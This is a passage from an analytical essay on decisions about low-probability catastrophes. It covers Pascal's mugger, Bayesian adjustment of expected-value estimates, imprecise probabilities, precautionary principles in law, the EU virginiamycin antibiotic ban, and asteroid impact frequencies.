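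Hiller and Hasan reply that Pascal has no reason to expect more from paying than from refusing, and they accept that if he had such a reason, perhaps he should pay. They add that someone with the powers the mugger claims would hardly need a wallet, so asking for it is evidence that the mugger lacks them. This evidence makes a reward for paying less likely, but it doesn't show that a reward for refusing is equally likely. Having no reason to think the two probabilities differ is weaker than having a reason to think they are equal.

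In the pencil case, the probabilities don't have to cancel so exactly, at least if we count only people now alive. If dropping the pencil raised the net probability of killing all 8 billion of them by 1 in 10¹⁵, the expected loss would be less than a hundred-thousandth of a death.

Real precautions can lower a risk through one mechanism and raise it through another. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives the example of a missile that has a one-in-a-billion chance of knocking an asteroid off course, and a one-in-5-billion chance of falling into the hands of a terrorist who wants to steer the asteroid towards Earth. If the terrorist were certain to succeed, having the missile would still reduce the overall risk by four in 5 billion. We have to estimate both mechanisms to know how much they offset each other.

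All of this concerns how much an action changes the probability of the catastrophe. Expected value already depends on that change, so this is no reason to use a different decision rule.

### How far the estimate could move

An estimate that would barely change if more evidence came in is more resilient than one that could easily change by a factor of a hundred. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends stating both the estimate and its resilience, for example by saying that a probability is 0.37 but that an hour's thought would probably move it up or down by a factor of two.

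A well-tested mechanism tends to make an estimate more resilient, but having a mechanism doesn't guarantee this. For example, between 1999 and 2008 physicists several times changed their argument that colliders couldn't make dangerous black holes.

Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell argued that shaky estimates deserve less weight. His *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second score more. To account for this, a beer-rating website adds ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars to each beer's real ones. The same formula would give the first restaurant about 4.0 stars and the second about 4.7.

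Karnofsky applied this idea to the value of an action. He starts with a prior, meaning what experience suggests about similar actions, and treats a new estimate as a measurement with some error. If both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the adjusted value is an average of the two, with each weighted by one divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation). Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then:

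adjusted value = estimate ÷ (1 + error²)

Here "error" is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. An estimate of 10 shrinks as follows:

| Error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | About 0.1 |

Karnofsky suggests that the error in a mugger's claim is about as large as the claim itself. A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so the more the mugger promises, the less the claim is worth.

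This result depends heavily on assuming a bell curve. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* points out that a bell curve makes a value ten standard deviations from the mean about 10²² times less likely than the mean, so anyone who starts with one has almost ruled out extraordinary opportunities before looking at the evidence. The essay also warns about double counting, since whoever made the estimate may already have lowered it because such opportunities are rare.

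Toby Ord, who wrote *Probing the Improbable* with Hillerbrand and Sandberg, made a more basic objection in the comments on Karnofsky's post. He agreed that raw estimates need adjusting, but said this concerned how to calculate expected value and was no reason to stop maximising it. Karnofsky answered that he considered the kind of adjustment used in Ord's paper inadequate. Ord replied that neither a normal nor a log-normal distribution was right for the cases in that paper.

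Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, compares a bet on a fair coin with an investment in a business he knows little about. The coin has a 50% chance of paying $100. He guesses that the business has a 60% chance of paying the same amount, then cautiously lowers his guess to 50%. He still thinks the investment deserves less weight. If only a third of his past investments had succeeded, for example, that record should make him doubt his estimate for the business much more than the one for the coin.

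This is sensible, but it suggests that the 50% for the business wasn't his final estimate. On the strict view, once he has included his record and everything else he knows, he should treat equal probabilities equally. Karnofsky comes close to agreeing when he says he would happily pay $1 for a reliable 10/*N* chance of saving *N* lives, however large *N* is. He also denies that people should automatically lower a probability because they are unsure of it.

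Resilience can still affect what to do next. Suppose two hazards each have a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $50 billion of damage this year, and preventing either would cost $10 million. The expected loss from each is $5 million, so prevention isn't worth the money. Engineers know the first hazard's rate well. For the second, there is a 1% chance that the true risk is one in 100 and a 99% chance that it is zero. A test to settle the true risk would be worth nothing for the first hazard but up to $4.9 million for the second, because there is a 1% chance that it would reveal an expected loss of $500 million that $10 million could prevent.

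Resilience, meaning how little an estimate would shift with new evidence, helps determine the probability. Once the probability is fixed, resilience affects the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before choosing, but it doesn't change the decision rule. A hazard that nobody understands may therefore deserve more research money than one with a well-tested mechanism.

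### Where to intervene and what to measure

Knowing how a disaster would happen can make prevention much cheaper. Suppose a dam failure and an unexplained hazard each have a one-in-100,000 chance a year of killing a million people, which is 10 expected deaths a year from each. The dam fails only if an extreme flood occurs (a one-in-1,000 chance each year) and an emergency gate then jams (a one-in-100 chance). For $10 million, engineers can install a gate that jams one time in 1,000, which prevents nine of the dam's 10 expected deaths a year. Spending the same amount on shelters might save 5% of the unexplained hazard's victims, which prevents half an expected death a year.

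The strict view allows for this, because it applies only when the response works equally well on both hazards. This may be the most important practical reason to care about mechanisms, since the same spending will rarely work equally well on two real hazards.

Researchers can also use a mechanism to work out what to look for. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* assumes that an asteroid large enough to cause human extinction hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, which is a one-in-a-million chance per century. If the population is rounded to 10 billion, removing that risk for a century would save 10,000 lives in expectation. Surveys costing about $100 million ruled out an imminent impact of that size, and the essay estimates the cost at roughly $10,000 per life saved.

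That is too generous to the surveys, because discovering that no asteroid is coming doesn't save anyone. They are valuable because they might have found one in time to deflect it, so the calculation should also include the chance that deflection would work. Using Ord and colleagues' figure of one large impact in a billion years would multiply the cost per life saved by ten.

Understanding a danger doesn't always make it controllable. Physicists can describe vacuum decay in detail, but nobody could stop it once it started. If a disaster can happen in several ways, preventing one of them may achieve little. An intervention can also make things worse, as the heart drugs did in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. People can sometimes control a danger without understanding it, as Semmelweis did in Vienna.

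### Reasons other people can check

A critic can examine each step of a causal chain but can do little with a bare statement that a risk is one in a million. Giddings and Mangano could check Plaga's black-hole calculation because he had published it.

Ord and colleagues recommend several checks of this kind. If a model of a catastrophe also predicts how often smaller disasters happen, researchers can compare those predictions with the historical record. Independent teams can repeat the calculations. Like Kent, Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team challenge another's assessment.

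Without such checks, people have an incentive to make large claims and reveal little. GiveWell criticizes donors who choose the charity with the highest estimated value for creating this incentive. A charity can attract them by saying it works on a promising problem and withholding details that might show it is achieving less than it should in theory. An agency that funded whichever hazard had the largest estimated loss would create a similar incentive.

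An argument that is easy to check can still be inaccurate. Karnofsky thinks that a rough formula may omit so much information that intuition would do better, and he would rather state the intuition openly and let others challenge it. Insisting on a mechanism has a similar drawback, because it favours hazards that are easy to explain.

Public checking can change the probability by exposing mistakes. It can also make a response more effective, since people are more likely to follow an evacuation order if they understand the reason for it. It would change the decision rule only if we thought that governments shouldn't impose burdens on people for reasons those people can't examine. That is a plausible principle about the fair use of power, but it doesn't make the unexplained hazard less dangerous, and a private donor doesn't have to follow it.

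### When the evidence doesn't support one number

Kaczmarek would change the rule directly, to let people ignore an outcome that could happen only under theories they scarcely believe. The warlord's bet still counts because it depends on snow in Los Angeles, which requires no new physics. The magician offers to save people in another dimension with a spell, and Kaczmarek would have to abandon his understanding of the world to believe that. He may therefore ignore the magician even if both offers have the same expected value.

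Kaczmarek tests the idea on an imaginary homemade device that would destroy the world if one theory of quantum gravity were true and do nothing if a rival theory were. Someone who finds the two theories equally credible shouldn't switch it on, however strange the outcome seems. He therefore lets people ignore an outcome only if the combined probability of all the theories that allow it is tiny.

Kaczmarek's rule could still exclude too much. It could let physicists ignore the chance that the science behind a safety report is wrong, because that danger depends on theories they hardly believe.

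Imprecise probabilities offer a stronger reason to change the rule. In an example from *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010), a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary. Some philosophers would represent the person's uncertainty with a set of probabilities, such as everything from 10% to 80%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains that the person updates every member of the set when new evidence arrives.

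Suppose two hazards could each kill a billion people, and the best single guess for each is one in a million, or 1,000 expected deaths. One has a well-tested mechanism, and the evidence supports anything from 500 to 2,000 expected deaths. The other has no known mechanism, and the range runs from zero to a million. A precaution would completely remove either danger, but the same money could save lives elsewhere. The right choice depends on the rule:

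| Lives the money could save elsewhere | Rule | Hazard with a mechanism | Hazard without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Use the best guess | Protect | Protect |
| 300 | Allow any choice that some number in the range supports | Protect | Either choice |
| 300 | Prepare for the worst number in the range | Protect | Protect |
| 5,000 | Use the best guess | Don't protect | Don't protect |
| 5,000 | Allow any choice that some number in the range supports | Don't protect | Either choice |
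| 5,000 | Prepare for the worst number in the range | Don't protect | Protect |

The two hazards have the same best-guess probability and the same stakes, so they always get the same treatment if we use only the best guess. If we use a range of probabilities, they can get different treatment, but the hazard with a mechanism doesn't always get priority. The permissive rule can require protection against that hazard while leaving protection against the other optional, whereas the worst-case rule can require protection only against the hazard nobody understands.

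Elga argues that no rule for acting on a range of probabilities is acceptable. Suppose someone's probability of rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80%. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. A second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, but the permissive rule lets the person refuse each one, because each would lose money on average at some probability in the range. Someone who knows that both bets are coming could plan to accept at least one. But then whether they may refuse the second depends on whether they accepted the first, even though the first doesn't affect what the second will pay.

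This is a serious problem for the permissive rule, but an agency still has to decide what to do when it lacks enough evidence for a single probability. Bradley examines several rules for imprecise probabilities in a thesis that discusses climate decisions, and reaches largely negative conclusions about how much they help.

Rethink Priorities uses imprecision to defend treating some tiny probabilities as zero. You can't reliably tell 10.4 cm from 10.6 cm with a ruler marked only in centimetres, and evidence may similarly be too coarse to tell a probability of one in a billion from zero. Rethink Priorities would allow a decision-maker to use zero in such a case, but acknowledges that this seems reckless if the probability is a missile's chance of stopping an asteroid. In that case, it suggests choosing a higher number from the range the evidence allows, because wasting a missile is a smaller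 mistake than failing to save the Earth.

Pascal's mugger could make the same argument, since handing over a wallet for nothing is a smaller mistake than missing quadrillions of happy days. Rethink Priorities answers that in the simple asteroid case the remote possibilities all favour firing, whereas in the mugger's case some favour refusing. So this use of imprecise probabilities still depends on knowing which choice is the dangerous one.

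Even if imprecise probabilities justify a different decision rule, a mechanism matters under that rule because it narrows the range of probabilities. Other evidence that narrowed the range as much, such as a long record of past cases, should have the same effect.

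## When law and precautionary principles accept plausibility in place of probability

A minister deciding about a new chemical may have no usable probability of harm, or only a range too wide to guide the decision. Since the 1980s, governments have written rules for such cases into treaties and statutes, usually under the name of the precautionary principle. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It bars states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The declaration does not specify how strong the evidence must be. Philosophers and courts have tried to specify this, and many of their answers depend on the mechanism by which the harm would occur.

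### Shue's three conditions

In *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, Henry Shue argues that people must act promptly and vigorously when three conditions hold together:

1. The possible losses are massive.
2. The losses have reached a "threshold likelihood". Nobody needs to know the exact probability, but scientists must understand the mechanism well, and the conditions it needs must be accumulating.
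3. The costs of prevention aren't excessive.

Beyond that minimal level of likelihood, he would ignore questions of probability entirely.

Shue calls threshold likelihood his "anti-paranoia requirement". Without it, the other two conditions would justify acting on any terrifying story with a cheap remedy, including that of Pascal's mugger, who threatens a massive loss and asks for only five dollars. His threat fails the requirement because nobody understands how his powers would work or has observed anything that would activate them.

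The argument for the rule starts from the fact that a massive loss of unknown probability could be quite likely. Shue thinks the only acceptable probability for such a loss is as close to zero as people can get at a reasonable cost, so they should keep reducing the danger until further reductions cost too much or they find compelling evidence that the probability is low.

Shue's conditions are sufficient for a duty to act, but he doesn't claim they are necessary. Astronomers understand well how an asteroid would do its damage, but the danger isn't building up, since a large impact is about as likely this century as it was in the last. So his rule neither requires nor forbids a space telescope to look for asteroids. It suits dangers that people are increasing themselves, such as the loss of Antarctic ice.

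Shue also considers what to do when scientists know the mechanisms but can't list every combination of conditions that would set them off. If the Greenland ice sheet melted completely, the sea would rise by seven metres. Melting Arctic ice could disrupt the Atlantic circulation that warms western Europe, and thawing Siberian permafrost would release methane. Researchers can't give a date or a probability for any of these events, but as far as they can tell, all of them depend on the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide, so cutting emissions should help prevent them all. If one turned out to have another cause, the cuts would still help against the others.

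A critic could reply that Shue has hidden the probability instead of removing it. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would certainly prevent a loss of $10 trillion. Judged by expected cost, it is worth buying if:

probability of the loss > $10 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 1 in 1,000

Someone who says that $10 billion isn't excessive assumes that the probability is above one in 1,000, or that avoiding such a loss is worth paying extra. If the true probability were one in a billion, the precaution would prevent an expected loss of $10,000.

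This objection is correct, and Shue partly concedes it by letting people stop taking precautions once they have compelling evidence that the probability is low. His rule shifts the burden of proof. Once scientists understand a mechanism and see its conditions building up, anyone who wants to do nothing has to show that the danger is improbable.

### How realistic a danger has to be

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner starts from a decision rule called maximin, under which people choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. The rule is appealing when no probabilities are available because it doesn't need them, but it is far too cautious for general use. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option is worth either 7 or 6 and another is worth either 15 or 5. Under maximin, people choose the first, even if the 15 is 99% likely.

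Gardiner would apply maximin only under conditions he takes from John Rawls. Probabilities must be unavailable or very unreliable, the decision-maker must care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the rejected options must have unacceptable outcomes. The outcomes must also be "realistic" in some adequate sense. His everyday example is buying insurance.

A case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, shows why the restrictions matter. A lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about the effect of adding iron acetate, which would harm animals that drink the water. The numbers show how bad each outcome is:

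| | If iron would save the lake | If the lake would recover anyway | If the lake would die anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding iron. Minimax regret, another cautious-sounding rule, considers how far each choice could fall short of the best alternative, and it favours adding iron. On expected value, adding iron is better if its chance of saving the lake exceeds 42%. So two rules that ignore probability give opposite advice about a choice that depends heavily on it. Gardiner's restricted rule doesn't apply here, because the worst outcome of doing nothing is a dead lake, which is hardly an acceptable minimum. His restrictions make maximin sensible, but they exclude many of the decisions people want help with.

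Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be "realistic" serves the same purpose as Shue's threshold likelihood, but Gardiner explains less about what qualifies. Resnik's rule is to take reasonable measures against threats that are "plausible and serious". It requires less evidence than Shue's, because an analogy with a known danger can make a threat plausible before anyone understands the mechanism well. It also requires less in response. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Resnik expects a reasonable measure to be effective, cost-effective, proportional to the threat and consistent with how people treat similar threats. A new fibre shaped like asbestos would meet Resnik's standard but not Shue's, and reasonable measures might be limited to animal experiments and masks.

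Scientists demand strong proof before accepting a new claim, because other researchers will build on it. Hansson thinks policymakers should use the same evidence and judge its strength in the same way, but may act when it is still too weak for scientists to accept the claim. In his invented example, pigs get liver cancer after eating nanoparticles also found in baby cream. The particles don't seem to pass through healthy skin, but nobody has tested infected skin. A toxicologist couldn't say that the cream causes cancer, but a regulator could still reasonably take it off the shelves until someone tests infected skin.

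He also argues that precaution must exclude dangers that are too implausible, because people can imagine harms on both sides of any choice, as they can with the dropped pencil. At a minimum, the evidence must make the danger more plausible than alternatives that would call for different action. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism fails this test. Large studies have found no connection, and the idea that the vaccine protects against autism is no less plausible.

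Hansson's main contrast is between two fears about nanotechnology. One is that some nanoparticles harm people, which is plausible because of their resemblance to asbestos, although everyone regularly breathes in nanoparticles without apparent harm. The other is "grey goo", in which tiny robots copy themselves until they have consumed everything around them. He would exclude grey goo because there are serious doubts that robots could ever replicate in the way required.

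However, Hansson's minimum test doesn't explain that verdict. Building self-replicating robots is surely more likely to produce grey goo than not building them, so no opposite possibility cancels the danger. The danger seems too remote to count, but that depends on how low a probability or how weak a mechanism people should ignore. Comparing a danger with its opposite is enough to dismiss the dropped pencil, but dismissing grey goo requires a threshold, and Hansson doesn't say what it is.

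### Official definitions and the danger of precautions

In February 2000, the European Commission explained that its version of the precautionary principle lets officials act when a preliminary scientific evaluation gives "reasonable grounds for concern", even if the evidence is incomplete. Their measures must be proportionate and consistent with earlier ones. They must examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting, and review their decision as new data arrive.

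In 2005 a UNESCO expert commission proposed that people act against morally unacceptable harm that is "scientifically plausible but uncertain", with the judgement of plausibility based on scientific analysis. Both definitions are closer to Resnik's than to Shue's, because neither requires a well-understood mechanism. OpenAI used similar wording in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which required a plausible causal pathway to severe harm before the company would formally track a dangerous AI capability.

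Some campaigners wanted a stronger rule. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They agreed that people should take precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm", and that the activity's proponents should bear the burden of proof.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein objects mainly that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing. Precautions create dangers too, so a rule against every threat of harm forbids the precautions as well as the activities they target. He thinks people overlook this because they concentrate on the most vivid danger, partly because of the probability neglect he had described earlier.

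After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors, utilities imported more fuel, and electricity prices rose. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the higher prices led people in Japan's largest cities to heat their homes less, and that at least 1,280 more of them died between 2011 and 2014 as a result. A strong precautionary rule could have either required or prohibited the shutdown, depending on whether officials considered only the risk of another nuclear accident or only the risk of deaths from cold.

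Requiring plausibility helps in part, because officials can then disregard side effects that are merely conceivable, and a precaution isn't blocked because it might do some unspecified harm. But death from cold is as plausible as death from radiation, and officials who face plausible dangers on both sides have to compare how likely and how serious they are. Under the Commission's requirement to examine costs and benefits, officials must make that comparison, and no definition of plausibility can replace it. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower precautionary rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

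There is also a formal objection. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson considered the rule that, when the fatal outcomes are equally bad, we should always prefer the option less likely to lead to one. He proved that this rule conflicts with other requirements that seem reasonable for any decision rule, including one that allows trade-offs between the chance of a fatal outcome and the quality of the non-fatal ones. Suppose one energy plan has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, while another has a slightly lower chance of causing an equally bad one but leaves millions of people without electricity. The rule would require us to choose the second plan, which hardly anyone would do.

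Boyer-Kassem replies that Peterson's principle isn't the one in the treaties, and that ordinary goods may not be commensurable with a catastrophe in the way Peterson's proof needs. The first reply seems right, since an official applying the Rio Declaration has no duty to minimise every tiny difference in risk. But the problem isn't confined to Peterson's wording, because H. Orri Stefánsson proved similar results for two other formulations in 2019. He found it hard to reconcile a precautionary rule with accepting any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. He left open whether to give up the rule, reject one of the other requirements, or avoid using the rule in certain situations.

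The rule could be repaired by letting it ignore small differences in risk, but many ignored increases could then add up to a large risk. Probability thresholds have the same problem. Shue's cost condition avoids Peterson's result by allowing trade-offs, but these require the judgement about probability that Shue's critics noticed.

### The virginiamycin case

In 2002 a European court had to decide whether a danger was plausible enough to justify a ban. Farmers had long added small doses of antibiotics to feed because the drugs made animals gain weight faster. One of these antibiotics was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced.

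The worry was about *Enterococcus faecium*, a gut bacterium that is normally harmless but can cause life-threatening infections in very ill patients. Virginiamycin kills the susceptible bacteria in a chicken and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Some of these could reach people on meat and either settle in the gut or pass their resistance genes to bacteria already there. Resistance to virginiamycin also protects bacteria against related medicines known as streptogramins. If resistant bacteria later infected a hospital patient, a streptogramin might not work.

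Claycamp and Hooberman (2004) report in *Risk Assessment of Streptogramin Resistance in Enterococcus faecium*, a draft for the FDA, that resistance to vancomycin, the standard drug, rose in the United States from less than 1% of enterococcal infections caught in intensive care in 1989 to about 25%. When the FDA approved a streptogramin called Synercid in September 1999, doctors had few alternatives and regarded it as a last resort for patients with resistant infections.

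There was also a worrying precedent in avoparcin, another feed antibiotic, which is closely related to vancomycin. Denmark had banned it in 1995 after researchers found vancomycin-resistant bacteria in farm animals. *Danish Integrated Antimicrobial Resistance Monitoring and Research Program* (Hammerum, Heuer and colleagues, 2007) explains that Denmark banned virginiamycin in January 1998 for the same reason.

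Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, describes how the European Union's scientists disputed the Danish case for banning virginiamycin. The Danish Veterinary Laboratory had admitted that there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors weren't yet using streptogramins. The European Commission then consulted its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition, which concluded in July 1998 that virginiamycin posed no "immediate risk to public health in Denmark". The committee thought that the Danish data didn't justify a ban, and that a full assessment would need figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people.

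About a week later, Denmark submitted an experiment on live rats as new evidence that resistance could be transferred. The committee replied, without giving reasons, that the experiment added no new information. In December the Council of member states' ministers banned virginiamycin and three other feed antibiotics throughout the EU.

Pfizer asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the ban. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the court's president refused in 1999 to suspend the ban while the case continued. He said that nobody could rule out increased resistance in human medicine, and that its consequences would be very serious.

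The Court of First Instance upheld the ban in September 2002. The judges held that the Council didn't have to prove the danger was real or wait for people to fall ill. But the Council could not take a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", based on "mere conjecture" that scientists hadn't verified. The judges thought that in this case the scientific studies gave the Council enough support for a link between the feed and resistance in people.

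According to the press release reprinted in *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (Times Higher Education, 2002), the judges said that the concept of risk involves "some probability" that the harm will occur, and they rejected zero risk as a goal. So the Council still had to judge probability, although it didn't need a number.

Pfizer argued that Danish doctors were treating these infections successfully, that resistant bacteria caused infections only in people with weak immune systems, and that new antibiotics could deal with any resistance. According to Segnana, the judges answered that the Council had to consider the whole EU, that vulnerable patients deserved protection, and that doctors benefit from having a choice of antibiotics. They also described resistance as "virtually irreversible", which made waiting for better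 data more dangerous.

Pfizer's best argument was that the Council had overruled its own expert committee. The judges replied that the committee only gave advice and had no political responsibility. If the Council rejected that advice, it had to give reasons of at least the same scientific standard. The Council had used parts of the committee's own analysis. The judges also allowed the ban on another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, although the committee had never given an opinion on it. They accepted that the Council could treat antibiotics used in both farming and medicine as a group.

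Segnana defends the result by arguing that scientists can describe an uncertain risk, but politicians have to decide whether the public should bear it. That is reasonable, but it makes the judgment weaker evidence for the ban than it appears, because the judges asked only whether the Council had made a "manifest error". The Council would probably have passed the same test if it had followed the committee and left virginiamycin on the market.

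### What researchers found after the ban

The later evidence supports some steps in the causal chain much better than others:

| Step | Evidence around the time of the ban | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Virginiamycin favours resistant bacteria in farm animals | Resistance was common on Danish farms | Resistance fell after the ban |
| Resistant bacteria reach people on meat | The same resistance gene turned up in animals and people | Researchers found resistant bacteria in meat from American shops |
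| The bacteria settle in the gut or pass on their genes | Genes passed between bacteria in live animals | One human study showed that bacteria of this kind can exchange genes in the gut, but nobody could measure how often resistance passes from animals to people |
| A patient's treatment fails because of resistance from farms | No Danish cases, since doctors weren't using the drugs | No direct count of patients |

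The evidence from farms is fairly strong. *Lower Prevalence of Antibiotic-Resistant Enterococci on U.S. Conventional Poultry Farms* reports that 66.2% of *E. faecium* samples from Danish chickens were resistant to virginiamycin in 1997, and 33.9% in 2000. Danish chicken farmers also voluntarily stopped using all antibiotic growth promoters in 1998, so the ban wasn't the only change. Resistance fell further after the avoparcin ban, from about 75% to 20% in Danish chickens in two years, and eventually to 5% or less, according to *Drug resistance reversal*.

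Banning avoparcin unexpectedly had no significant effect on vancomycin-resistant bacteria in pigs for several years. Hammerum and colleagues explain that the gene for vancomycin resistance was on the same mobile piece of DNA as a gene for resistance to tylosin, another feed antibiotic. Farmers were still using tylosin, which probably kept both genes common. Vancomycin resistance fell in 1999 and 2000, after farmers had cut back on tylosin. The ban addressed the right danger, but the account of how resistance persisted had left out tylosin's probable role.

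The evidence about people is weaker. *The Risk of Some Veterinary Antimicrobial Agents on Public Health* reports streptogramin resistance genes in 25% of virginiamycin-resistant bacteria from Danish pigs and chickens, and in 29% of bacteria from farm workers. This fits the theory, but farm workers have much closer contact with animals than shoppers do. In 1999 *Use of antimicrobial growth promoters in food animals and Enterococcus faecium resistance* warned that the history of avoparcin and vancomycin might be repeating itself with virginiamycin and Synercid. The FDA's draft found the transfer through food "biologically plausible" but also reported that resistant bacteria from animals and from people had different patterns of resistance genes, which is hard to explain if most human resistance comes from farms.

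Claycamp and Hooberman estimated the danger anyway. They couldn't measure how much human resistance came from food, so they tried two assumptions:

| Share of resistance that comes from food | Chance per American per year of a resistant infection that may impair Synercid treatment |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 to 14 in 100 million |
| 100% | 7 to 140 in 100 million |

They took the 10% from a European study of vancomycin resistance, which put an upper limit of 11.5% on transfer from food animals to hospital patients. On that assumption, they expected an average of 2 to 39 cases a year in the United States. Over a 70-year life, each person's chance would be roughly 0.5 to 10 in a million. The FDA's cutoff for cancer from animal-drug residues is one in a million, which falls within that range. However, an infection that is harder to treat isn't the same harm as cancer.

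In November 2005 the FDA (2005) announced that it would not revise the draft because the comments it had received didn't fill the critical gaps in the evidence. American farmers could use virginiamycin to promote growth until 2017, when the agency finished phasing out that use for all medically important antibiotics.

European and American officials therefore made opposite choices about much the same mechanism, and both lacked the same number. The Danish data show that banning a feed antibiotic can reduce resistance on farms, but not how many patients benefited, and newer drugs later reduced the need for Synercid. The European decision still looks defensible, because evidence supported several steps of the mechanism and resistance would have been hard to reverse. A minister who gave more weight to the lack of known human cases could have defended waiting.

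### Theoretical risk in trade law

The World Trade Organization (WTO) had already judged a similar dispute, in which the United States and Canada challenged Europe's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against Europe because the ban wasn't based on a proper risk assessment. The judges said "theoretical uncertainty" isn't the kind of risk a country should assess, because scientists can never prove that a substance will do no harm.

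One expert in the case had estimated that hormones in beef would give breast cancer to one woman in a million. The Appellate Body gave this little weight because he hadn't based it on his own studies of hormone residues in meat. The court in Luxembourg, by contrast, accepted a mechanism without an estimate of its probability. The two courts were applying different rules, but both wanted evidence about the specific danger.

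Trade law also applies different tests to different dangers. For additives and contaminants in food, the treaty refers to the "potential" for harm, which the Appellate Body interpreted as possibility instead of probability. For pests and animal diseases, the treaty refers to "likelihood". In a dispute over Australia's ban on Canadian salmon, also in 1998, the Appellate Body held that "likelihood" requires an assessment of probability, though a country may express it in words instead of numbers. A plausible route to harm can therefore support a food ban more easily than a quarantine, more because of the treaty's wording than because of the dangers themselves.

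International courts have since applied precaution to environmental harm. In 2011 judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, advising on deep-sea mining, said that states must not disregard "plausible indications of potential risks". In July 2025 the International Court of Justice treated precaution as part of the care that states must take to prevent significant harm to the climate. Its opinion is advisory, and is little guide to how weak a plausible case can be and still require precaution, because the evidence for climate change is so strong.

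### Counting false alarms

If officials act on plausible dangers, some of those dangers will turn out not to exist, but acting on a false alarm isn't always a mistake. If ten dangers each have a 10% chance of being real, officials should expect about nine false alarms, and precautions against all ten may still be worthwhile if they are cheap and the harms are large.

In a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. They concluded that only four were false alarms: food irradiation, the sweetener saccharin, a disease of American corn, and the swine flu scare of 1976. In many of the others, they thought the danger was real or scientists still didn't know whether it was.

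This is useful evidence that critics exaggerate, but four in 88 isn't the rate at which precautions turn out to be needless, because Hansen and Tickner started with cases that critics had chosen to complain about. Those could include the worst examples, or leave out hundreds of small, pointless rules that nobody wrote about. The count also depends on how one treats unresolved cases. Someone who thinks regulators should have to show that a danger was real would count many of these as false alarms until regulators had shown this.

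A better study would list every precaution an agency took in, say, 1990, and follow all of them. Even then, some of the evidence needed to judge a successful ban would be missing, because nobody can observe the infections that virginiamycin would have caused if European farmers had kept using it.

The severity of the errors matters as well as their number. After the saccharin alarm, sweetener packets in America carried warning labels for more than twenty years. In the swine flu scare, the American government vaccinated over 40 million people against a pandemic that never arrived, and the vaccine appears to have caused several hundred cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can paralyse and sometimes kill.

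## Asteroid defence: observing first and acting at set thresholds

Astronomers can usually find out within months whether a particular asteroid will hit the Earth, whereas nobody may ever know how many patients the virginiamycin ban helped. Astronomers also have better evidence than anyone assessing a collider or a new chemical, because they have a record of past impacts, understand the mechanism well, and can track each asteroid they find.

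### How often asteroids hit

The damage an asteroid does depends mainly on its energy, which is half its mass times the square of its speed. In 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres across exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia with the energy of about half a megaton of TNT. It damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured over 1,500 people (Borzych, 2025, *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination*). An asteroid about twice as wide exploded over Siberia in 1908 and caused destruction up to 35 kilometres away.

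Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, use a simple formula for how many impacts of at least *E* megatons to expect each year:

impacts per year = 0.03 × *E*^−0.8

For stony asteroids hitting at 17 kilometres per second, it gives the intervals in the third column:

| Diameter | Energy, megatons | Average interval, 2002 formula | Newer estimate |
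|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.05 | 3 years | About 10 years |
| 60 m | 10 | 210 years | About 5,000 years |
| 140 m | 130 | 1,600 years | |
| 1 km | 47,000 | 180,000 years | |
| 2 km | 370,000 | 960,000 years | |

The newer figure for 60-metre asteroids comes from *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025), a briefing by a NASA orbit specialist. It implies that such impacts are more than twenty times rarer than under the old formula, which relied largely on counts of craters on the Moon. So the base rate is very uncertain even for the best-studied of these catastrophes. This uncertainty matters less once astronomers have found a particular asteroid, because they calculate its probability of impact from its orbit.

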